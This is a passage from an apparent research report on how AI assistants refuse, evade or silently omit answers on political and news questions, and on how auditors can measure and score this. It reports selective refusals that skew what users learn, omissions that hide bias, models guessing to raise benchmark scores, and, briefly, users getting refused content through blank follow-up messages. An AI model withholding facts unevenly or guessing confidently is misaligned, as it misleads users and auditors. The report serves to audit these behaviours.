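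Nahar and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A developer that trains a model to satisfy users could therefore end up replacing honest refusals with guesses. Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare. With two refusals, adding that the assistant had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

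### Looking for the answer elsewhere

When an assistant doesn't answer, people can look the answer up elsewhere without working out what the gap means. The best evidence on whether they do comes from a field experiment in China, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them a free tool for getting around the blocks for 18 months. Some of these students were also encouraged to read foreign news for four months, first through newsletters about the sites and then through news quizzes with small cash rewards.

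Nearly half the students who got a tool for bypassing internet censorship in China never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that under 5 percent of students who weren't encouraged to read foreign news used the tool for it. Encouragement raised average reading of the *New York Times* Chinese site from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week.

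Students kept reading after the rewards stopped, and about 23 percent of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of the blocked news, which is hard to judge without having read any of it, and that fear of the government probably wasn't what had kept them from reading it earlier.

The news also changed what students believed. According to SCCEI, newly exposed students were 42.4 percent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, and their trust in China's government was 21.3 percent lower. But this knowledge spread slowly. When one student read foreign news and learned of a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang note that people in China are somewhat aware of censorship but can't fully correct for it.

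Users who are refused an answer are probably more likely to look elsewhere than these students, who had no particular question in mind. Someone who asks an assistant about a minister's trial already wants to know about it and can open a search engine in seconds. Users are closer to the students' situation when the assistant answers but omits something, because a user who thinks they have the whole answer has no reason to search.

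The experiment suggests that a refusal should point to a specific source. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang said in a summary from the American Economic Association. Gemini's election message in 2024 suggested Google Search, which left users to find a good source themselves. The students received much stronger encouragement than a link, so a link alone might have a smaller effect.

#### Leaving or trying again

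A model sometimes refuses a prompt in one conversation and answers a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared such conversations in chat logs from 15 models to estimate how much a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message. Thirteen combinations of model and conversation set gave precise estimates. In seven of them, a refusal lowered that chance by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

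Comparing all refused and answered conversations would have been misleading, because people who send risky prompts often leave early whatever the reply. For the model Koala-13b, that comparison gave a drop of 21 points, but the adjusted estimate was about 3 points and could have been zero.

Some users kept trying. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, 41 percent of the messages that followed a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model respond again, often with the content it had refused. Of the follow-up messages that contained text, 78 percent repeated or escalated the original request. Persistent users may therefore get answers that others never see.

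These users are not typical of people asking about politics. Kireyev studied English prompts with some sign of risk, many from enthusiasts and testers, and several of the models date from 2023. The logs also stop when a user leaves, so they don't record whether the user went to a search engine or gave up.

Other studies confirm that people dislike refusals. Kireyev describes Stefan Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models. Replies normally won 36 percent of comparisons, but refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that in a smaller study by Joel Wester and colleagues, about 105 people found brief refusals more frustrating than ones that explained or redirected. Neither study shows whether people later found the missing information.

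### When fewer refusals hide the bias

A fall in refusals can mean that an assistant has become more open, or that its omissions have become harder to notice. Suppose one version of an assistant declines 20 questions about unfavourable facts concerning party B, and the next version answers them with vague remarks about the party's long history. The refusal rate for B falls from 20 percent to zero, but the user still learns only 20 of the 40 unfavourable facts.

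Users of the first version could count the refusals, look up those questions or complain to the company. Users of the second might not know there was anything to look up. The refusal rate would also have fallen to zero if the new version had answered all 20 questions fully, so the rate alone can't show whether the answers improved or the refusals just became harder to notice.

Omissions are even harder to notice, since few users would compare many models' answers as Noels and colleagues did. Omissions can also be common where refusals are rare, as in the answers about Utah's mail ballots.

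When an assistant refuses openly, the reason it gives may be false, and a suspicious user may imagine something worse than the truth. The refusal also helps only users who act on the warning that information is missing. But it leaves a record that a user or auditor can check, so open refusal is safer than silent omission when an assistant is going to withhold a fact anyway.

### An experiment on beliefs

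To measure how uneven refusals affect beliefs, researchers could invent two political parties, so that nobody starts with an opinion of them. Each party would have 20 documented facts, 8 of them unfavourable. Participants would ask an assistant one question about each fact. The assistant would answer every question about party A, and the researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of five versions of its replies about party B.

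| Version | Facts missing about B | Unfavourable share of facts received |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | None | 40 percent |
| Balanced refusals | 2 unfavourable, 3 others | 40 percent |
| Selective refusals | 5 unfavourable | 20 percent |
| Selective evasions | 5 unfavourable | 20 percent |
| Selective omissions | 5 unfavourable | 20 percent |

In the omission version, replies would give true but minor details instead of the key fact. Afterwards, participants would estimate what share of all 20 facts about each party was unfavourable, and earn more for a closer estimate. They would also report how many answers they thought were missing, to measure whether they noticed the gaps.

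If the assistant refused selectively, someone who ignored the refusals would estimate 20 percent, while someone who treated every refusal as bad news would correctly estimate 40 percent. The balanced version would show whether the second person understood the pattern or was simply suspicious, because treating every refusal as bad news there would give an estimate of 55 percent.

Half the participants assigned to each version would get a search tool containing all the facts. The researchers would use their searches to see who looked for missing answers, and would use the other half to measure how well people correct for gaps without help. If estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers would need about 250 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. With five versions, each tested with and without the search tool,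 they would need about 2,500 people in total.

A second round could use real parties and their supporters to test whether people are less suspicious when an assistant withholds bad news about their own side. Companies could also adapt Kireyev's method by surveying users who asked nearly identical questions but happened to get different treatment. That would work only where refusals vary by chance, so it would reveal little about requests that a model always declines, where users may miss the most.

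## How can an auditor measure whether refusals fall unevenly?

An auditor can measure uneven refusal by asking an assistant pairs of questions that differ in only one respect, repeating each question, and comparing how often the assistant answers each version. Small decisions about which replies count as refusals can hide a large gap or exaggerate a small one. Kashif and colleagues ran into several of these problems when they audited three small models.

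### Choosing a comparison and matching the prompts

The audit compared how models respond to prompts about Americans and North Koreans. Each prompt gave a person's nationality and one of six mental health descriptions, then put that person in one of five situations, such as renting a room or working with a colleague. This produced 60 prompts, or 30 pairs that differed only in nationality. In one set, the researchers asked the models how they would feel about the situation, and in a second set, they asked what someone should do, for instance about housing assistance. They sent two versions of every prompt, so each model gave 60 replies about each nationality in each set.

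Matching makes it likely that nationality caused any consistent difference in refusals, but nationality can matter for several reasons. Many countries restrict dealings with North Korea, and Kashif and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have triggered refusals related to sanctions. An auditor could test this by adding Iran, which is also heavily sanctioned, and a repressive country that isn't. If refusals rose only for North Korea and Iran, sanctions would be a more likely cause than repression.

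It also helps to include a harmless subject as a control, as Timoneda did with pizza, and to choose the comparison and the counting rule before seeing any results. An auditor with five topics, six languages and three counting rules has 90 possible comparisons, and four or five of them would probably look significant at the usual 5 percent level even if the model treated everyone alike.

### Repeating each prompt

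A model that refuses a prompt 30 percent of the time has about a one in three chance of answering it three times in a row (0.7³ = 0.34). With 20 tries, the chance of seeing no refusals is below 0.1 percent. Timoneda planned three conversations for each combination of model, topic and user, but raised the number to 50 before the main analysis.

*Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2025) shows how many refusals an auditor can miss by running a test only once. The researchers asked six models to fill in a questionnaire about the stigma of abortion as each of 627 invented women. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused outright. It refused for 52 women in the first run, 64 in the second and 55 in the third, even though the researchers had set it to generate text with little randomness.

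Those totals are similar, but the women were often different. Llama refused 107 of the 627 at least once and only 17 in all three runs. The refusal rate is therefore 17.1 percent if one refusal in three runs is enough, 2.7 percent if all three must be refusals, and 9.1 percent if every run counts equally. The last figure is the best to report, because adding runs would raise the first figure and lower the second even if the model didn't change.

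Sharma and colleagues dropped the 17 women who never got a completed questionnaire and averaged the valid runs for the other 90. But Llama refused 61.2 percent of the women without a high school education at least once, compared with 4.2 percent of those with some college, so the averages rest on fewer replies for the least educated women. Readers can see this only if the refusal rates are reported too.

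Each repeat should start a new conversation, and the auditor should record the exact model version, date and settings.

### Sorting the replies

An auditor needs at least three labels for the assistant's responses: answer, partial answer and abstention. Abstentions are worth dividing into refusals and evasions, with technical failures kept separate from both.

| Label | Example of a reply |
|---|---|
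| Answer | The court sentenced the minister to four years in prison. |
| Partial answer | The court convicted the minister of taking bribes. |
| Refusal | I can't discuss this case. |
| Evasion | Corruption trials play an important part in public life. |
| Technical failure | No text, because the connection timed out. |

A false reply, such as "six years", still counts as an answer here, and the auditor records its accuracy separately. Opinion questions need different labels. Timoneda distinguished replies that gave a view, declined to give one, or stated one side as fact.

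Some replies don't clearly fit any label, and how an auditor labels them can change the result. In the first set of prompts, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. But 7 of its 17 answers about North Koreans and 18 of its 40 answers about Americans opened with a reminder that it was an AI. Counting those replies as refusals would raise the totals to 50 for North Koreans and 38 for Americans, and lower the ratio to 1.32.

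Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer, so that readers can apply a stricter or looser definition of refusal. Readers can also see that Llama, when it answered, hedged at about the same rate for both nationalities.

### Checking the labels by hand

To find refusals, the researchers searched every reply for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", and flagged any reply shorter than 50 characters. In the second set of prompts, Llama refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The original search looked only for a straight apostrophe in "can't", so it missed 20 refusals about North Koreans that contained a curly one. It found the other 38 and all 33 refusals about Americans, which cut the ratio to 1.15.

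The uncorrected search would have labelled 340 of the 360 replies (94 percent) correctly, but it hid most of the gap because all its mistakes were in one group. High overall accuracy, such as the 97 percent agreement between the Oversight Board's judge and human reviewers, is therefore reassuring only if the mistakes are spread fairly evenly between the groups.

Mistakes can also inflate a gap. In the first set, the search flagged 67 replies, but a person who read them found that four were real answers with a phrase such as "I cannot" partway through. All four were about North Koreans, and counting them as refusals would have raised the ratio from 2.15 to 2.25.

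An auditor should hand-check a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies from each group. Kashif and colleagues read nearly all the doubtful flagged replies, but they checked the unflagged ones only by searching for other refusal phrases, so they can't say precisely how many refusals they missed. An auditor can choose the sample size with a rule of thumb: if a reader finds no missed refusals in *n* random unflagged replies, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. Finding none in 300 unflagged replies from each group would put the rate below about 1 percent in each.

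An LLM judge is less likely to make an error because of an apostrophe, but it can misjudge a reply when it doesn't see the context. Timoneda had two judges score answers about Nazism from 0 to 10, where 10 was complete condemnation. At the end of the conversation, the user asked "was it evil or not?", and the models usually replied "Yes". The judges saw only that one word, and in many cases one gave it a 5 and the other a 0. The average score for these last answers was 7.3 for Grok and 5.3 for Gemma, which made both models seem to have softened under pressure. When Timoneda scored the short answers in context, both averages rose to 10.

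Timoneda also compared the judges' scores with human scores from the earlier abortion pilot, which tested a GPT model. The judges came within one point of the human score on 78 percent of the 145 answers they scored. This supports their scores on abortion, but the check did not cover the five other systems or any of the main study's answers. One person supplied the human labels in each of these two audits, so neither can show how often two careful readers would disagree. A new audit should use at least two human labelers.

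### Comparing the rates

Repeated replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so ten replies to one prompt contain less information than one reply to each of ten prompts. Survey statisticians have a formula for this:

effective number = replies ÷ (1 + (repeats − 1) × correlation)

The correlation between tries at the same prompt is 0 if the outcome of one try doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if every try has the same outcome. If an auditor asks 40 questions about each of two parties, asks each question ten times, and finds a correlation of 0.5, the 400 replies about each party provide only about as much information as 73 independent replies.

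If the assistant refuses 30 percent of the time for one party and 20 percent for the other, the gap is 10 points. Treating all 400 replies as independent gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 6 points, so the gap looks real. With the effective number of 73 replies, the margin is about 14 points, so there might be no gap.

Matched prompts recover some of this precision. The auditor calculates the difference in refusal rates within each of the 40 pairs, then averages the differences. Because questions that are sensitive for one party are often sensitive for the other, the differences usually vary less than the rates do. If the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin falls to about 8 points and the gap is distinguishable from zero.

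Writing more questions often helps more than repeating the same ones. At the same correlation, 200 questions asked twice would also produce 400 replies, but they would carry about as much information as 267 independent ones. The auditor still needs some repeats to see whether the assistant refuses a question consistently or only by chance.

Kashif and colleagues calculated their intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They drew 10,000 random samples of their prompts, in which a prompt could appear more than once or not at all, and kept the replies to each prompt together. The middle 95 percent of the resulting ratios ran from 1.52 to 3.31 for the first set and from 1.51 to 2.07 for the second. Both intervals are well above 1, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain.

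Timoneda made a similar correction because each conversation contained three answers to much the same question. On abortion, the correction raised the standard error from 0.009 to 0.015 for the estimate of how Claude's refusals varied with the user's politics. The pattern was still statistically significant, but less certain than it had seemed without the correction.

A report should give the refusal rate for each group as well as the ratio, because the ratio can fall while the gap between the groups grows. Llama's refusal rates rose from 72 and 33 percent in the first set to 97 and 55 percent in the second. The ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.76, but the gap grew from 38 to 42 percentage points.

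### Counting refusals before deleting them

Many bias audits delete refusals before scoring replies, because a score for "I can't assist with that request" seems meaningless. Kashif and colleagues tested what happens when refusals stay in, using seven tools: two word lists, a program that detects toxic comments, and four LLM judges that decided whether a reply was biased.

The table shows results for the first set of prompts. A ratio above 1 means the tool found more bias in replies about North Koreans. For the word lists, the ratio compares average scores, and for the judges, it compares the share of replies they flagged.

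| Tool | Ratio without refusals | Ratio with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 |

Including the refusals shrank the gap measured by three of these tools. The tools counted most refusals as unbiased, and Llama refused more often when the subject was North Koreans, so its treatment of them looked better.

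HurtLex seemed to be the exception only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and the list of hurtful words included "can". Once the researchers removed that entry, the ratio with refusals fell to 0.77. The remaining three tools didn't help either, because the toxic comment detector flagged no refusals and the two Gemma judges flagged most replies of every kind.

A better judge probably wouldn't solve this, because each tool checks one reply at a time. The unfairness appears only when someone compares refusal rates between groups, since a polite refusal is not biased in itself. The Llama judge did describe the refusal itself as unequal service in 10 of 154 cases, but it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans and could not detect which group got more of them.

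Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the refusal rate for each group before any filtering and the bias in the remaining answers. Neither result can replace the other. Among the replies that Llama and the other two models completed, several tools still detected more bias in those about North Koreans.

The audit can't show how common gaps in refusal rates are in current assistants. All the refusals came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that was run in a compressed form, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused nothing. But removing refusals from the data erases any gap in refusal rates, whichever model produced the data.

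### Dropping refusals, scoring them at the midpoint, or bounding them

Refusal rates show who gets fewer answers. To estimate how the missing answers distort what users learn, an auditor also has to assume what those answers would have contained. Suppose that, in the earlier two-party example, the auditor has no list of facts about party B, only the assistant's replies: 20 refusals and 80 answers, 20 of them unfavourable.

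| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Party B's unfavourable share |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 25 percent |
| Score each as halfway between favourable and unfavourable | 30 percent |
| Bound them | 20 to 40 percent |

An auditor who drops refusals assumes the missing answers resemble the others on average, while one who scores refusals at the midpoint assumes the missing answers are evenly balanced. Both methods give a single number that looks precise but is wrong here, since the true share is 40 percent.

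An auditor can calculate bounds on the share of unfavourable answers without assuming what the missing answers contain. Counting all 20 missing answers as favourable or neutral gives the lowest possible share, 20 out of 100. Counting them all as unfavourable gives the highest, 40 out of 100. The width of the range always equals the share of answers that are missing.

A range this wide can still be informative. The assistant answered every question about party A, so A's share is exactly 40 percent. B's record therefore can't be worse than A's and could be up to 20 points better. An auditor who has good reason to think that the missing answers are at least as unfavourable as the others could raise the lower bound from 20 to 25 percent, and anyone who doubts that assumption can still use the wider range.

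#### What midpoint scoring does to real results

Timoneda compared dropping refusals with scoring them as 5 on the 0 to 10 abortion scale. The main measure is a slope, which is the average number of points a model's answer moves for each step from a strongly conservative user towards a strongly liberal one. A positive slope means that the model's answers move towards the user's view.

| Model | Slope, refusals dropped | Slope, refusals scored at 5 |
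|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Scoring abstentions at the midpoint makes a model that usually abstains look moderate and consistent, even if its few answers differ sharply between users. This scoring shrinks DeepSeek's slope by three quarters.

Scoring refusals as 5s can also make a slope steeper. On climate change, Gemma refused mainly when the user was a sceptic, and the answers it did give stayed close to the scientific consensus, near 10. Replacing its refusals with 5s lowered the average for sceptics and raised the slope from 0.20 to 0.69, so Gemma appeared to agree with sceptics much more than its answers showed.

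One argument for midpoint scoring is that someone who reads a balanced account of abortion may come away with a middling impression, so a 5 could describe the message they received. But a 5 can't describe the view the model would have given, and it makes little sense for a bare refusal, which presents neither side.

#### When a conclusion survives the worst case

Timoneda placed every refused answer about abortion at whichever end of the scale would weaken the slope most, then at whichever end would strengthen it most. For GPT-5.5, the slope could be anywhere from 0.32 to 1.08. Every value in that range is positive, so the conclusion that GPT-5.5 moves towards the user's view holds whatever the missing answers would have been. GPT-5.5 took a position in 649 of its answers to users who had revealed their politics, so few answers were missing.

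Claude's range is −2.55 to 2.59. Its slope among the 65 answers it gave was 0.30 and statistically significant, but the refused answers could have reversed it or made it many times steeper. Gemma never answered, so its range is −3 to 3, the widest the scale allows. Claude's slope may not be zero, but its answers alone can't settle the question. The pattern in whom it answered, however, doesn't depend on any missing scores.

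### How Lee bounds narrow the range

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful. In 2009, the economist David Lee proposed a way to narrow them with one extra assumption. For an assistant, the assumption is that changing the user's type can only add answers or only remove them. If an assistant answers more liberals than conservatives, for instance, the assumption implies that it would answer a liberal in every conversation where it would answer a conservative.

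Suppose an assistant answers 20 of 100 liberal users and 10 of 100 conservative ones. Under the assumption, 10 of the liberal answers come from conversations that would have got an answer either way, and the other 10 are extra. The auditor doesn't know which answers are the extra ones, so the method tries both extremes:

1. Calculate the share of liberal answers that are extra. Here it is (20 − 10) ÷ 20, or half.
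2. Remove that share from the top of the liberal answers and average the rest.
3. Start again, remove the same share from the bottom, and average the rest.
4. Subtract the conservative average from each result.

If ten liberal answers scored 6, ten others scored 9, and the conservative answers averaged 5, the difference in averages would be 2.5 points. Removing the ten highest liberal scores would reduce the difference to 1 point, and removing the ten lowest instead would raise it to 4. The true difference for conversations that would get an answer either way is between 1 and 4 points.

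Timoneda applied this method to the abortion answers for strongly liberal and strongly conservative users. The last two columns give the possible difference between the two groups' average scores.

| Model | Answered, liberal and conservative users | Lee bounds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90 and 76 percent | 3.53 to 3.66 | 1.47 to 4.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 and 16 percent | 7.77 to 8.39 | −6.26 to 9.51 |
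| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31 and 9 percent | 1.15 to 2.19 | −7.11 to 8.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 and 35 percent | −0.43 to 4.57 | −7.95 to 8.13 |

For DeepSeek, worst-case bounds don't establish the direction of the difference, but Lee bounds put it at nearly 8 points or more. Mistral's result is weaker than it looks, because allowing for the limited number of conversations widens its range to 0.02–3.33, which barely excludes zero. Claude answered conservatives seven times as often as liberals, so the Lee method removes 86 percent of the conservative answers, and the resulting range includes zero.

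Timoneda's evidence for the extra assumption is that refusal rates changed with the user's politics, but those rates show only the net effect. DeepSeek could have answered some conversations only for liberals and others only for conservatives, just as the assistant in the Russian and English example declined different questions in each language. In that case, Lee bounds would be too narrow. They also apply only to conversations that the model would answer for either user, which are a small minority if it abstains most of the time.

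### When excluded refusals can change a result

Auditors don't need elaborate bounds when refusals are very rare. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports that AI assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions about the news, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in an earlier BBC study. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages in May and June 2025.

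The researchers excluded refusals and had journalists rate 2,709 replies to a shared set of questions. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. If all 17 refusals were to these questions, counting all or none of them as problems would change the figure by only about 0.3 percentage points. Another 34 replies were missing for other reasons, including technical failures and journalists' illness. Counting all or none of the 51 missing replies as problems would keep the figure between about 44 and 46 percent.

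That reassurance applies only to the overall figure. The assistants could have given at most 92 replies to each shared question, so if all 17 refusals had been to the same question, they would have been nearly a fifth of its replies. The figure also excludes evasions, which would have stayed in the set as ordinary replies that a journalist could mark down for lacking context.

Exclusions mattered more in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a study of European values. It compared the replies of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to European Social Survey questions with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. Each model got every question 20 times, in English. Refusals and unusable replies ranged from 0.8 percent for Mistral Large to 20.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

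To compare all ten models on the same questions, the researchers left out the eight questions that at least one model had refused all 20 times. Two of these were the questions people had skipped most often. 14.9 percent of people did not say where they stood between left and right, and 13.2 percent did not say how often they thought women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. The comparison therefore lost some of the most contentious questions, including the most direct one about political position.

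Under this rule, one model's refusals can remove a question for the other nine. Excluding such questions lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.746 to 0.745 and GPT-5.5's from 0.607 to 0.581, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means complete agreement with the people surveyed. The gap between the two models grew from 0.139 to 0.164, although neither had changed its answers.

Wightman and colleagues tested how much their results depended on chance by resampling the models' replies, including refusals, along with the survey respondents. This widened the interval for DeepSeek V4's score from 0.608–0.609 to 0.594–0.650. Differences between social groups, such as the models' closer agreement with richer and better-educated people, were much more stable.

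This is good evidence that random variation in the replies didn't create those differences. It doesn't show what the eight missing questions would have added, because the resampling could only remove more questions. A fuller report would give the refusal rate for each of the eight and compare smaller groups of models on the questions they had all answered.

### Asking again

An auditor can sometimes recover a missing answer by pressing for it or asking in another language. Suppose the assistant declined 20 questions about party B, and asking again gets 12 answers, all unfavourable. The auditor now has 92 answers, 32 of them unfavourable, and the bounds on B's share of unfavourable answers narrow from 20–40 percent to 32–40 percent.

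The 12 new answers show that the assistant could supply those facts. They don't show what the other eight answers would have been, and those may differ because the assistant kept refusing to give them. The auditor must also still count the first replies as refusals, since an ordinary user might not ask twice.

Pressing a model after it refuses is less reliable for questions of opinion. When Timoneda asked about Catalan independence, Mistral took a position in 1 percent of its first replies, 13 percent after one push and 61 percent after a second. When users had revealed nothing about themselves, DeepSeek always refused the first time they asked. The 37 answers it gave them later averaged 3.12 on a scale from 0 (strongly for Spanish unity) to 10 (strongly for independence), so its initial refusals may have hidden a lean towards unity.

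But pressure can also change an answer. GPT-5.5 gave its view on pineapple pizza from the start, without refusing. On a scale where 10 was strongly in favour, its average score still rose from 6.5 in its first replies to 7.8 after one push and 9.8 after a second. The second push asked for a straight answer without caveats, which turned a mild preference into a plain "Yes". Some of DeepSeek's apparent lean could have come from the same kind of pressure.

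Asking in another language avoids the pressure. But a model's assessments can differ between languages, so this method works better for documented facts than for opinions.

Researchers can also steer the model past its refusal and score the answer it then gives, a more technical approach that Kashif and colleagues attribute to Rom Himelstein and others. Because the researchers have altered the model's behaviour, that answer is open to the same doubt as one obtained under pressure.

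## How should an evaluation score an evasive answer against a wrong one?

An evaluation should usually penalize an evasive answer less than a wrong one, because a user who learns nothing is better off than one who learns something false. The difference in penalty depends on how much harm an error would do and on whether the assistant lacked the fact or withheld it. Changing the penalties can change whether assistants seem to be improving or getting worse.

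### Did chatbots get better or worse?

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the results for ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025.

| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debunked the false claim | 51 percent | 65 percent |
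| Repeated the false claim | 18 percent | 35 percent |
| Did not respond to the claim | 31 percent | 0 percent |
| Failures, counting only false claims | 18 percent | 35 percent |
| Failures, counting false claims and non-responses | 49 percent | 35 percent |

NewsGuard (2025) led with the finding that false information had nearly doubled, but it also reported that the broader failure rate fell by 14 points. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because the broader rate also counts non-responses as failures.

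Suppose a non-response does a fraction *c* of the harm of a false claim. Measured in false claims, the total harm per 100 replies was then 18 + 31*c* in 2024 and 35 in 2025. The two are equal when *c* is 17/31, or about 0.55. The chatbots therefore got slightly worse if two non-responses do as much harm as one false claim (*c* = 0.5), but improved if three do as much harm as two false claims (*c* = 0.67).

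NewsGuard describes the change as a tradeoff in which chatbots began searching the web and stopped declining to answer, but often relied on poor sources. This can't be the whole explanation, because Perplexity got worse without having any non-responses to replace. According to The Decoder, it debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. The results for a single chatbot are rough, however, because each one received only 30 prompts.

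Non-responses may also have disappeared less completely than it seems. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) counted 38 non-responses among 330 replies from 11 chatbots, or 11.5 percent. NewsGuard tests different claims in each audit, and some may be easier to avoid than others. Still, the European Broadcasting Union's audit from that spring also found very few refusals on news questions.

Some of the non-responses in 2024 may have been the right replies. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests each claim with three kinds of prompt: an innocent question, a leading question, and a request from a "malign actor" who wants to produce misinformation. If a chatbot tells the malign actor only that it can't provide an answer, the monitor counts that as a non-response, although many people would want the chatbot to refuse.

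NewsGuard itself has grouped refusals differently. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* summarises a NewsGuard investigation that used 570 prompts. The chatbots repeated false claims in 181 replies, 29 of them with a disclaimer. NewsGuard classed the other 389, including 144 refusals, as containing no misinformation. Counting refusals as failures would have raised the failure rate from 32 to 57 percent.

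#### Results from 2026

In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The rate was 35 percent in August 2025. The public summary gives no rate for non-responses, so the drop may mean that the chatbots debunked more claims or that they started declining to answer again.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test in which NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran in July 2026. On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them. Unlike NewsGuard's own audits, the test had no malign prompts, and it defined a debunk more strictly, so the results aren't directly comparable.

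To count as a debunk, a reply had to begin with a direct and accurate answer, accurately analyse the premise or its sources somewhere, and reach the right conclusion. NPR called a reply "muddled" if it met only some of these conditions, and counted it as a failure. For example, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, then mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Google objected that many of the "failed" replies contained useful context and links. That is a fair reason to report muddled replies separately, but a warning in the sixth paragraph won't help someone who stops reading after the first.

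After NPR sent Microsoft failed queries from the test, the company's search engine, Bing, stopped showing AI summaries for them. This is a complete fix if only false claims count as failures, but no improvement if non-responses count equally.

### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

An evaluator can base the penalty for a wrong answer on how sure an assistant should be before it answers, instead of choosing the penalty by instinct. That level of certainty, expressed as a probability, is the confidence threshold, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points.

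Suppose an assistant has a probability *p* of being right. If it answers, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is positive when *p* is greater than *t* and negative when it is less. An assistant therefore maximizes its expected score by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. The table shows the expected score for an assistant that is 60 percent sure.

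| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50 percent | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75 percent | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90 percent | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Under the same rule, an abstention loses 1 point compared with a right answer, and a wrong answer loses 1 ÷ (1 − *t*) points. An abstention therefore loses 1 − *t* times as many points as a wrong answer, so NewsGuard's break-even ratio of 0.55 corresponds to a threshold *t* of about 45 percent.

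That threshold is also the share of the extra answers that were right. As non-responses fell by 31 points, debunks rose by 14 and false claims by 17, so on balance 14 of every 31 extra answers, or 45 percent, were right. Anyone who wants a chatbot to be more certain than that before it answers should prefer the 2024 results. For example, at a threshold of 50 percent, the 2024 chatbots score 33 out of 100 (51 − 18) and the 2025 ones score 30 (65 − 35).

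#### Formula scoring in exams

Exam designers have long used a version of this rule, called formula scoring. On a multiple-choice question with *k* options, a wrong answer loses 1 ÷ (*k* − 1) points. A student who picks at random has a 1 in *k* chance of gaining a point, so their expected score is zero.

With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, so guessing raises a student's expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25 percent. A student who can rule out one option has a one in three chance, and so still gains on average by guessing. Formula scoring removes the expected gain from blind guessing, but it doesn't require the student to be fairly sure before answering.

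Formula scoring is a poor model for questions without listed options. A question about a person's birthday has 365 plausible answers, so formula scoring would set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1/364 of a point, which would barely deter guessing. For open questions, the penalty has to be based on the harm a wrong answer would do. A voter could reasonably want 95 percent confidence in a registration deadline, which means a penalty of 19 points, but accept much less confidence in a suggestion of which candidate's website to read first.

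### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

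"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Under accuracy scoring, each wrong date gets the same score as "I don't know".

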